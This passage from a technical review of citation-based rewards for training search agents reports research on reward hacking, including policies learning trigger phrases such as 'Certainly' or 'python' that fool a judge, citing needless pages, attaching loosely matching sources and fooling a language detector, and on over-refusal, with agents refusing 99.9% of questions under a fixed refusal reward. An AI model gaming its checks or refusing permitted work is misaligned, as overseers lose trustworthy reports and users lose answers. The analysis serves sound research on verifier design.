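| The singer was born in 1981 | Met | Met |
| The singer starred in the film | Not met, film never named | Met |
| The film came out in 2002 | Not met, film never named | Not met, no source for the year |
| The singer was born in the birthplace | Met | Met |

A statement has to pass three checks. First, a judge checks that the agent's final response names every hidden entity in the statement. Next, a program collects the text that the agent's tools returned from the web addresses the agent cited, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports the statement with the names filled in. Finally, a program checks that the statement connects to the agent's answer through other supported statements.

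The connection check gives a statement credit only if a chain of verified statements links it to the answer. The last statement connects the birthplace to the singer, and the third connects the singer to the film. If the third statement fails, the film's release date is no longer linked to the answer and earns no credit, even with an excellent source. Without this check, an agent could earn credit by citing the release date of any film from 2002.

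This makes some of the judge's mistakes much more harmful than others. In this example, every route to the answer passes through the last statement, so if the judge wrongly rejects it, all five statements lose their credit.

CaRR gives this credit only when the final answer is correct. With the weight of 0.3 that the researchers chose, the reward for a correct answer is

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements met / highest share in the group)

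The first rollout meets 3 of 5 statements and the best meets 4 of 5. The first therefore gets a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.925, and the best gets 1. A rollout with a wrong answer gets 0, however many statements it meets.

GRPO can turn a small difference in reward, such as 0.925 versus 1, into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and four earn 1 while the other four earn 0.925. With a reward for the final answer alone, the policy would learn nothing from this group. With CaRR, the four that earn 1 get an advantage of +1.00 and the other four get −1.00, the same as if those four had answered wrongly. If seven rollouts earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.925 because the judge wrongly rejected one statement, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65.

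CaRR discourages shortcuts less in groups with more wrong answers. If four rollouts are wrong, two earn 0.925 and two earn 1, their advantages are −1.00, +0.92 and +1.08, respectively. Training then reinforces the less thorough rollouts almost as strongly as the thorough ones. A correct answer always earns at least 0.7, so in a group of eight it can get a negative advantage only if at least six answers are correct.

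### What CaRR changed in trained agents

The researchers first trained two models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on example searches, then continued with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions. They compared CaRR with an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and with E-GRPO, an earlier method that gives wrong answers partial credit for finding the right hidden entities. During reinforcement learning, each rollout could use up to 64,000 tokens of context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger model with context limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

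| Training | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | BrowseComp-ZH, 128k | xbench-DeepSearch, 128k | GAIA, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Outcome reward | 16.0 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| E-GRPO | 13.1 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| CaRR | 17.9 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

On BrowseComp, training on the outcome reward raised the score with a context of 64,000 tokens but lowered it from 20.5% to 18.9% with 128,000. CaRR raised the 128,000-token score from 20.5% to 24.8%. The outcome reward probably taught the agent to stop early, so it would gain little from the extra context. After an initial dip and a slight recovery, its number of tool calls kept falling during training, while the CaRR agent's rose.

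One published example compares an agent trained on the outcome reward with one trained with CaRR. The question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s, and its clues lead from a charity that supports three health organisations through a hospital, a city, its buses and a highway. Both agents correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". The outcome-reward agent took 21 rounds, considered Ottawa and St. Paul for the city, and left the city out of its response. The CaRR agent took 41 rounds and identified the charity, the hospital and the city (Kingston, Ontario), with sources for each.

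CaRR's effect on citations was modest. On a sample of BrowseComp questions with about ten statements each, the agent gave a complete chain of evidence for an average of 4.5 statements per question before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on the outcome reward and 5.2 after training with CaRR.

Another example raises a doubt about the judging. The question describes a spy who accidentally blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers, but the page the CaRR agent cited describes an old acquaintance recognising him. The agent noted this mismatch in its reasoning but cited the page anyway, and the researchers present the question as fully solved. If the judge accepts such citations during training, the agent could learn to attach a similar-sounding source to any clue it can't confirm.

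In a test on ten rollouts, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with people on 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. The rollouts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show how well the judge handles an agent that has trained against it.

The researchers also tested the 4-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed one at a time. The table shows the percentages of correct answers at 128,000 tokens.

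| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| CaRR, weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| CaRR, weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| CaRR, weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| Weight 0.3, without the check on hidden entities | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
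| Weight 0.3, without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Weight 0.3, with credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Removing the connection check lowered performance by 2.4 to 6.3 points, and the researchers say that the agents then collected credit for entities unrelated to the answer. Removing the check on hidden entities lowered performance less. None of these versions removed the check against the cited pages, so the results show that rewarding more complete answers helped, but not how much the citations themselves mattered.

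The worst change was to give wrong answers credit for the statements they met. On all four benchmarks, the resulting agent did worse than one trained on the outcome reward alone. The cause is again how GRPO computes advantages. If seven of eight rollouts run out of context and the eighth gives a wrong answer that meets some statements, the eighth is the only rollout with any reward. It therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

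CaRR needs questions that have known answers and contain clues it can turn into statements, which rules out most requests for a report. The skills learned this way still seem to carry over to report writing to some extent. On DeepResearch Bench, which tests long reports, the larger model scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training on the outcome reward and 42.0 after training with CaRR.

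### Citing too much

A policy can also raise a citation reward by citing more sources, whether or not it needs them. Under CaRR, the judge reads all the cited pages together and accepts a statement if any of them supports it, so an extra page can raise the reward and isn't directly penalised. CaRR limits this by using at most 20 cited addresses. The cap stops an agent from citing everything it has opened in a long search, but the reward still doesn't penalise citing 20 pages instead of four. The trained agent cited only 4.3 pages on average in the BrowseComp sample, so the cap probably made little difference there.

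DR Tulu's citation reward has a similar gap. Its judge checks each claim separately but reads all the passages cited for that claim together. Adding passages can turn partial support into full support, and it lowers the score only if the judge calls the whole set irrelevant.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) penalises unnecessary citations directly. The agent searches Wikipedia and gives a short answer with a list of the passages it relied on. A judge compares these passages with a known list of the facts needed to answer the question. *Coverage* is the share of those facts that the passages contain. *Redundancy* is a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the passages are repetitive or irrelevant. The penalty is 1 when more than about half are.

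For each rollout, they convert the answer reward, coverage and redundancy into standard deviations above or below the group's average, and combine them:

advantage = 2 × answer reward + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

The redundancy penalty works when the rollouts all cover the same facts. If seven of eight correct rollouts cite only what they need and one cites everything, that one is 2.65 standard deviations above the average in redundancy and gets an advantage of −2.65. But coverage has three times the weight. If the seven selective rollouts cover three of the four facts and the one that cites everything covers all four, that one gains 3 × 2.65 for coverage and loses only 2.65 for redundancy, so its advantage is +5.29. On hard questions, where selective agents tend to miss something, this reward could still teach a policy to cite everything. The main results measure answers and refusals,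 so they don't show whether this happened.

This reward also gives wrong answers credit for good evidence, which did a lot of harm in CaRR's experiment. In a group where half the answers are correct and half the rollouts have full coverage, a wrong answer with high coverage gets +1 and a correct answer with low coverage gets −1, before any redundancy penalty. Crediting wrong answers may do less harm here because the judge has a list of the facts the answer requires. CaRR's judge never compares the intermediate entities with the correct ones, so a wrong answer could earn credit for a chain of evidence through the wrong entities.

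### Letting the agent say that it lacks evidence

Checking citations can expose an answer without evidence, but the agent still has to learn what to do when the evidence is missing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues mainly aimed to train their agent to reply "not enough information" in such cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the reward for refusing varies.

A fixed reward for refusing failed badly when reinforcement learning started from the ordinary model. Even with a reward of 0.05, the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. KnowRL's reward had already produced near-total refusal in some runs by Amatya and colleagues, and this result shows that a search agent can learn the same behaviour. GRPO probably contributed because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven rollouts are wrong and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65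 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead made the reward for refusing depend on the question. Before this training, they estimated *p*, the chance that an agent trained without a reward for refusing would answer the question correctly. The basic reward for refusing is 1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 called the "courage" factor. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when *p* is above roughly a quarter if γ is 0.2, or above one half if γ is 1. They also lowered the reward for refusing when the agent refused more often than these estimates predicted, and raised it when the agent refused too rarely.

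The table shows averages over three question-answering datasets for agents that first learned from example searches. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Reward for refusing | Correct, all questions | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Depends on the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

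The reward that depends on the question led to higher precision and more correct answers than the fixed one. But it requires running an earlier agent on every training question, and the estimates from those runs may become outdated as the new agent improves.

### How often judges misread citations

All these rewards depend on a judge that can tell whether a source supports a claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight language models on this task. They generated a long report on 25 topics, including calculus and penguins, and inserted errors, such as wrong dates and links to unrelated pages, into about 60% of its claims. This gave 624 pairs, each with a claim and a cited source.

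Each judge decided whether the source in each pair was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. For example, one claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it describes the sum as infinite, so it doesn't support the claim. Six language models voted on the correct labels, and a person reviewed every decision and settled the models' disagreements. By these labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims.

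The judges' F1 scores on support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, close enough that the differences could be chance, but their errors differed much more. The two judges in the table have nearly the same F1 score, yet GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the claims that their sources supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The figures in the last column are calculated from the published F1 scores and rejection rates.

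| Judge | F1 on support | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 18% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 47% | about 2% |

F1 scores alone would give a developer little reason to prefer either judge, even though their error rates differ. If an agent made 100 claims, its sources supported 80 of them, and the same error rates applied, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 15 good citations and accept 3 bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 38 good citations and accept at most one bad one.

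All eight judges were too strict about relevance. They called between 42.9% and 72.0% of sources relevant, compared with 79.3% in the labels. The prompt may explain part of this, because judges were asked whether the source provides "supporting information for the claims", which overlaps with the question about support. A judge that follows this wording could reasonably call the calculus textbook irrelevant. Leung and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say it was the most frequent cause of disagreement on relevance.

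Price didn't predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest models, had the highest F1 on relevance (0.91), and Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive, had the highest on support (0.75). Both had also voted on the labels, which could have raised their scores. When Leung and colleagues looked only at cases where the voting models had disagreed, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on support.

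A strict judge might teach an agent to hedge too much or cite too little. Under DR Tulu's formula, if a judge rejects 47% of supported claims, a specific claim with a good citation earns an F1 of about 0.53 on average, while a vague sentence that needs no citation earns 1. The agent could therefore raise its reward by replacing specific claims with vague ones, unless the rubric penalises the loss of detail. A strict judge might also encourage copying if it rejects accurate paraphrases more often than exact wording.

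Leung and colleagues trained no agent, so these effects are untested. Their error rates also come from one document full of deliberate mistakes, and a real agent's errors may be easier or harder to detect. In the closest training result, Shao and colleagues replaced both of DR Tulu's GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the small model from which they had trained the agent. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3 with the small model as judge and rubric writer, and 59.6 with the GPT models. This suggests that a weak judge can be good enough, but the citation reward was active for only the first 650 steps, so the comparison mostly tests how well Qwen3-8B writes and applies rubrics.

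## Errors that the summariser and the verifier share

If a summariser changes Britney Spears's birthplace from McComb to Jackson, a verifier that reads only the summary will find full support for the false claim that she was born in Jackson. A more accurate verifier would reach the same verdict, because the error is in the summary.

### The text the verifier reads

A verifier can check a claim against the live page, a stored copy of the page, an extract such as a search snippet, or a summary. Each choice copes with some problems and not with others:

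| Text the judge reads | False detail added by the summariser | True claim whose support the agent never saw | Page that changes after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live page, fetched again | Detectable | Accepted | May cause a wrong verdict |
| Stored copy of the full page | Detectable | Accepted | No effect |
| Snippet or opening part of the page | Usually detectable | Often rejected | No effect |
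| Summary | Hidden | Usually rejected | No effect |

A verifier can check a claim against the live page to see whether a reader who follows the link will find it there. A lucky guess with a well-chosen link passes this check. It fails if the verifier instead uses the text the agent read, which shows whether the agent had grounds for the claim when it wrote it.

In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues' agent, the citation judge reads snippets stored under identifiers. CaRR, the reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, gives its judge what the tools returned from the cited URLs: search snippets, the first 10,000 characters of each page the agent opened, and the text around any keyword the agent searched for within a page. GopherCite's reward model reads a quotation, and the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues uses stored web pages.

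None of these four rewards relies on a summary during training. RECON and Wan and colleagues' agent both summarise pages, but their verifiers compare the final answer with a reference answer, which a false summary can't change. This protection matters for Wan and colleagues' agent because it uses the same Gemini model as summariser and judge. Adding a page summariser to a citation reward would remove this protection, unless the judge still read the original text.

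DR Tulu comes close to this arrangement after training. During training, a program truncates long pages, but when Shao and colleagues test the agent, Qwen3-8B summarises them. The policy therefore learns to cite original wording but later has to cite from summaries. Shao and colleagues also switched to a different browsing tool for the tests and found that this made little difference, but this doesn't show whether the summaries are accurate.

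The choice of text that a judge reads can also distort comparisons between agents. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, Shao and colleagues measured how many cited claims had full support in their sources. They used the cited snippets where an agent supplied them, as DR Tulu does, and fetched the web page where an agent gave only a URL. A judge may find support more easily in a short snippet than in a long page, which would favour agents that supply snippets.

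### One false detail in twenty claims

Suppose the summariser's mistakes put a false detail into 50 of every 1,000 claims the agent makes. A judge that reads the original pages and catches 90% of these details wrongly rewards five of the claims. A judge that reads only the summaries wrongly rewards nearly all 50. Raising the first judge's detection rate to 99% would cut its errors to one claim in 2,000, but the same improvement in the second judge would barely reduce its errors.

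A detection rate of 90% is realistic for some errors. Leung and colleagues tested judges that read the content of the cited pages. These judges rejected nearly all claims whose meaning an edit had reversed, and about 86% of claims with the subtlest edits, such as a wrong attribution or a half-truth. But these errors were deliberate, and a summariser's own mistakes may look more plausible to another language model.

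A false summary doesn't always change what the policy learns. If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group repeat "Jackson" and earn the same reward, the mistake has no effect on the update. But suppose one of the eight agents checks a second page, writes "McComb" and cites both pages. The judge finds Jackson in one summary and McComb in the other, and gives the claim only partial support. If the rewards are otherwise equal, that agent's rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so training would discourage the search that found the correct answer.

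A judge can also reject a true claim because the support lies outside the stored text. Suppose the agent learns about McComb from one site but cites a longer biography, which mentions the birthplace after 12,000 characters. Under CaRR, the judge has only the first 10,000 characters unless the agent also looked up a keyword near that sentence. Without that lookup, the judge rejects the claim, although a reader who followed the link would find the support.

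This rejection is partly fair, since the agent cited a passage it had never read and could have cited the first site instead. Still, such cases could outnumber the false details. If the support for 10% of the 950 true claims in the earlier example were outside the stored text, an otherwise perfect judge would reject 95 true claims. Unlike invented details in summaries, which cause false positives, short extracts mostly cause false negatives.

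### Different models with the same mistakes

Giving the verifier the original page removes the summariser's mistake from the evidence, but the verifier may still misread the page in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

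Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more mistakes. But more accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both the summariser and the verifier with stronger models should reduce the number of mistakes, but the two may share a larger fraction of those that remain.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that matches its own. They underrated more accurate models because a judge rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong. Earlier studies had found that judges favour their own model's text, and this result suggests that the preference can extend to related models. Shared errors are enough to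 produce it, even if the judge doesn't favour a familiar style.

These judges had no web page to consult. A judge that can see the page should rely less on what it learned in training, so the effect is probably weaker for citation checks. It could still matter where a page is unclear. If the summariser fills a gap with a false claim learned in training, a judge that learned the same claim is more likely to accept it.

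Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to checking citations. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred on the same pairs. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

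effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous decisions.

Choosing judges from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the overall average to 0.46.

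Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, since the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones even on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label. A better reason for caution is that some of the errors may not matter for citation checking. About half of the wrong labels on pairs that all nine judges got wrong were "contradiction", and a citation judge that mistook an unmentioned claim for a contradicted one would still correctly mark it as unsupported.

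Newer results also show shared errors, though the size of the effect varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Both kinds of judge may read criteria too literally. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared errors come from the labels.

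All these correlations are between judges or between models answering the same question, not between a summariser and a judge, but they can still give a rough idea of how often a summariser and a judge would make the same error. Suppose the summariser misreads a fraction *a* = 5% of the points on a page and the judge misreads *b* = 10%. If their errors have correlation φ, the chance that both misread the same point is *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

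| Correlation | Both misread the point | Share of the summariser's mistakes that the judge also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.21 | 1.9% | 37% |
| 0.39 | 3.0% | 61% |

At the correlation Kohli found, the combined error is about six times what it would be if the two models erred independently. The number of wrong rewards would be somewhat lower, because they can misread a point in different ways, and the judge may then reject the claim.

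### Support falls as agents search more

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared agents' finished reports with the pages they cited. A program paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages again, and passed them to a judge. The judge accepted a claim only if the page supported its facts, numbers and dates. In one experiment, the researchers changed the maximum number of tool calls and recorded the percentage of claims that passed:

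| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall was 42 percentage points. A check on links and topics alone would have missed the decline, because more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of cited pages were relevant at every setting. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that the models fail to keep facts matched to their sources.

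This is plausible, but a claim that fails the check isn't necessarily false. An agent that has read 100 pages may state a true fact but attach the wrong link. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which could penalise longer reports if they cite less often. Strict judging probably explains part of the low scores, since the judges that Leung and colleagues tested with a version of this method often rejected supported claims. But equally strict judging throughout wouldn't produce the decline. The smaller changes could be noise, because some of the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with samples of only a few dozen claims.

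The decline matters for training because some rewards encourage longer searches, as CaRR's did. CaRR's judge reads all the cited pages together, so it wouldn't detect a fact attached to the wrong page if the agent had cited the right page elsewhere. DR Tulu's judge checks each claim against its own citations, so it would be more likely to detect the error.

### Separate measurements of each component

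The available error rates describe one component at a time. RECON's check of 100 summaries counted lost information but didn't involve a judge. Leung and colleagues measured judges that read page content, with no summariser in between. Onweller and colleagues measured the finished reports, where a mistake could have come from the search, the writing or the judge, and they didn't train an agent.

A developer can't safely multiply these rates together, because that assumes the errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agent verification in their survey. They also list how correlated errors interact with the size of the rollout group as unexplored.

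DR Tulu's successful run with Qwen3-8B as the judge suggests that a policy and its judge can share a base model without ruining training. But the agent read shortened pages rather than summaries during training, so this result doesn't show what happens when a summariser and a judge make the same mistakes.

Researchers could test the effect of shared errors directly by adding false details to a known share of summaries and training two agents on them, one with a judge that reads the original pages and one with a judge that reads the summaries. Comparing how often each agent repeats the false details would measure the effect of what the judge reads. Repeating the test with summarisers and judges from the same model family, and then from different families, would measure the effect of correlated errors.

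## How a verifier's errors change what the agent learns

Two verifiers that make the same number of mistakes can have very different effects on training. If the mistakes are random, the policy usually still learns the task, but more slowly. If the verifier makes the same mistake whenever an output has some feature, such as a particular phrase, the policy may learn to produce that feature instead.

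### Random errors slow learning

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. A correct output then earns reward with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*. The difference in expected reward is

J = 1 − *a* − *b*

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0, the verifier rewards wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and below 0 it rewards wrong outputs more often.

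GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference matters, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In a large group, correct rollouts therefore have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones, as *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows.

The table applies this to three verifiers, using their measured error rates in mathematics. One column assumes that half of the rollouts are correct, and the other assumes 6%, roughly the success rate of Wan and colleagues' agent on BrowseComp.

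| Verifier | J | Advantage gap, half correct | Advantage gap, 6% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.21 |
| Rule on MATH-500 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.97 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| Judge on MATH-500 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The last two verifiers have a similar J, but AceMath-7B-RM mostly rejects correct answers while the judge accepts many wrong ones. On hard questions, the judge accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. These false positives raise σ, which shrinks the gap to a quarter of its proper size. J alone therefore understates the harm of false positives on hard questions.

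Rad and colleagues model how training changes *w*, the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version, with learning rate η,

d*w*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × [*w*(1 − *w*)]²

Whether *w* rises or falls depends only on J. If J is above 0, *w* falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is. If J is 0, *w* stays the same on average, and if J is below 0, *w* rises towards 1. Learning is also slow when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong.

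This result assumes that errors are random, updates are small, the policy sometimes answers correctly, and there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the penalty's effect balances the reward's. A lower J moves that point closer to the reference model, so longer training can't make up for a noisy verifier.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. A test suite checked each program, and the researchers flipped its verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

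| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at the point the model predicts. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisier runs would have caught up with more training.

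False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to their analysis of the last stage of training, but that analysis predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, which contradicts the result. The early stage explains the result better. When 12.8% of programs are correct, the advantage gap is 1.56 if all errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives.

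One well-known result seems to contradict the theory. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Spurious Rewards* (2026) found that random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Part of the training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the test problems before. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. So an improvement after training isn't by itself evidence that the verifier was informative.

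### An unreliable summariser has the same effect

An earlier example had a summariser that sometimes omitted the answer and sometimes supplied it from memory. Let *o* be the chance of an omission on the right page and *m* the chance of an answer from memory on a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, the two pages then differ in expected reward by

1 − *o* − *m*

This has the same form as J. Omission acts as a false negative for good searching, and answering from memory as a false positive. With the rates in that example, 20% and 30%, the difference was 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

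If the verifier also makes random errors, an agent that answers correctly with probability *c* earns reward with probability *a* + J*c*. The *a* is the same for both pages and cancels out, which leaves

reward gap between the right page and a wrong one = J × (1 − *o* − *m*)

A verifier that errs 10% of the time in each direction has a J of 0.8. Combined with the summariser above, it gives a gap of 0.4, so two components with moderate error rates remove more than half of the reward for choosing the right page. If the summariser instead omits the answer from long pages 60% of the time and recalls it on wrong pages 50% of the time, the gap is −0.1 even with a perfect verifier, and training favours the wrong pages.

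The product formula holds only if the verifier's errors don't depend on the summariser's, so it fails when the verifier accepts a false claim because the same claim appears in the summary. The formula also leaves out the agent's chance to search again after an omission, which would make *o* smaller in practice.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group give wrong answers, but one contains a phrase that makes the judge accept anything. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The update makes the phrase more common in later groups. Once half of the rollouts use it, those get +1.00 and the rest get −1.00. When all eight use it, every advantage is zero, and the policy can no longer learn from the question.

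A rollout that the judge accepts at random also gets +2.65. But random acceptances go to rollouts with different features, so their effects largely cancel out over many updates, whereas the phrase earns reward every time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an otherwise exact verifier. They used a variant of GRPO, with four rollouts per problem, to train models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 without tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

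| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
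| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while the "python" error left it unable to do the task. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote imitation Python code and made up its output, since they had no way to run it.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by two quantities. One is how often the untrained model produces the trigger. The other is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that outputs containing it would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than the others. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B on many three-word triggers, of which these four are typical:

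| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A trigger with a positive conditional advantage becomes more common along with correct answers. The policy then earns full reward whether or not its answer is right, so learning plateaus. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage teaches the policy a habit that interferes with solving the problem. For example, the trigger "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

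"Let me verify" was rarer. As the policy learned to solve the problems, its correct answers seldom contained the phrase, so it disappeared before training could reinforce it. This explanation is plausible, but some of the outcomes could be due to chance, since each trigger had only one training run and the frequencies of the two negative triggers differ by only about a factor of two.

In another version of the "python" error, the verifier accepted the trigger only half the time, and the policy didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends on whether the outputs are truly correct, so it doesn't change with how often the verifier errs. A simpler explanation is that correct arithmetic earned reward every time and the trigger only half the time, so the policy gained more by learning arithmetic.

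The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse with it, probably because the policy learned to shift its answers toward the accepted side.

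Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic. A search agent could similarly learn to avoid a phrasing that a strict citation judge rejects, which is harmless only if the alternative is equally useful to the reader.

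These triggers were artificial, but policies trained against real judges have found similar ones.

### The same mistake on one question or on many

Some verifier errors are persistent but not easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept certain wrong programs every time. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about 105 tests per task.

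The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 steps, the models trained on them solved only 0.2 points fewer held-out problems than the others, and the study rules out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. About half of the rewarded false positives were truly wrong programs, but the share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong programs.

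A likely reason is that each verifier error was specific to one task. A program that wrongly passes the tests for sorting a list gets no reward on a task about dates, so the policy had no exploit to learn that worked across tasks. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find exploits that these missed.

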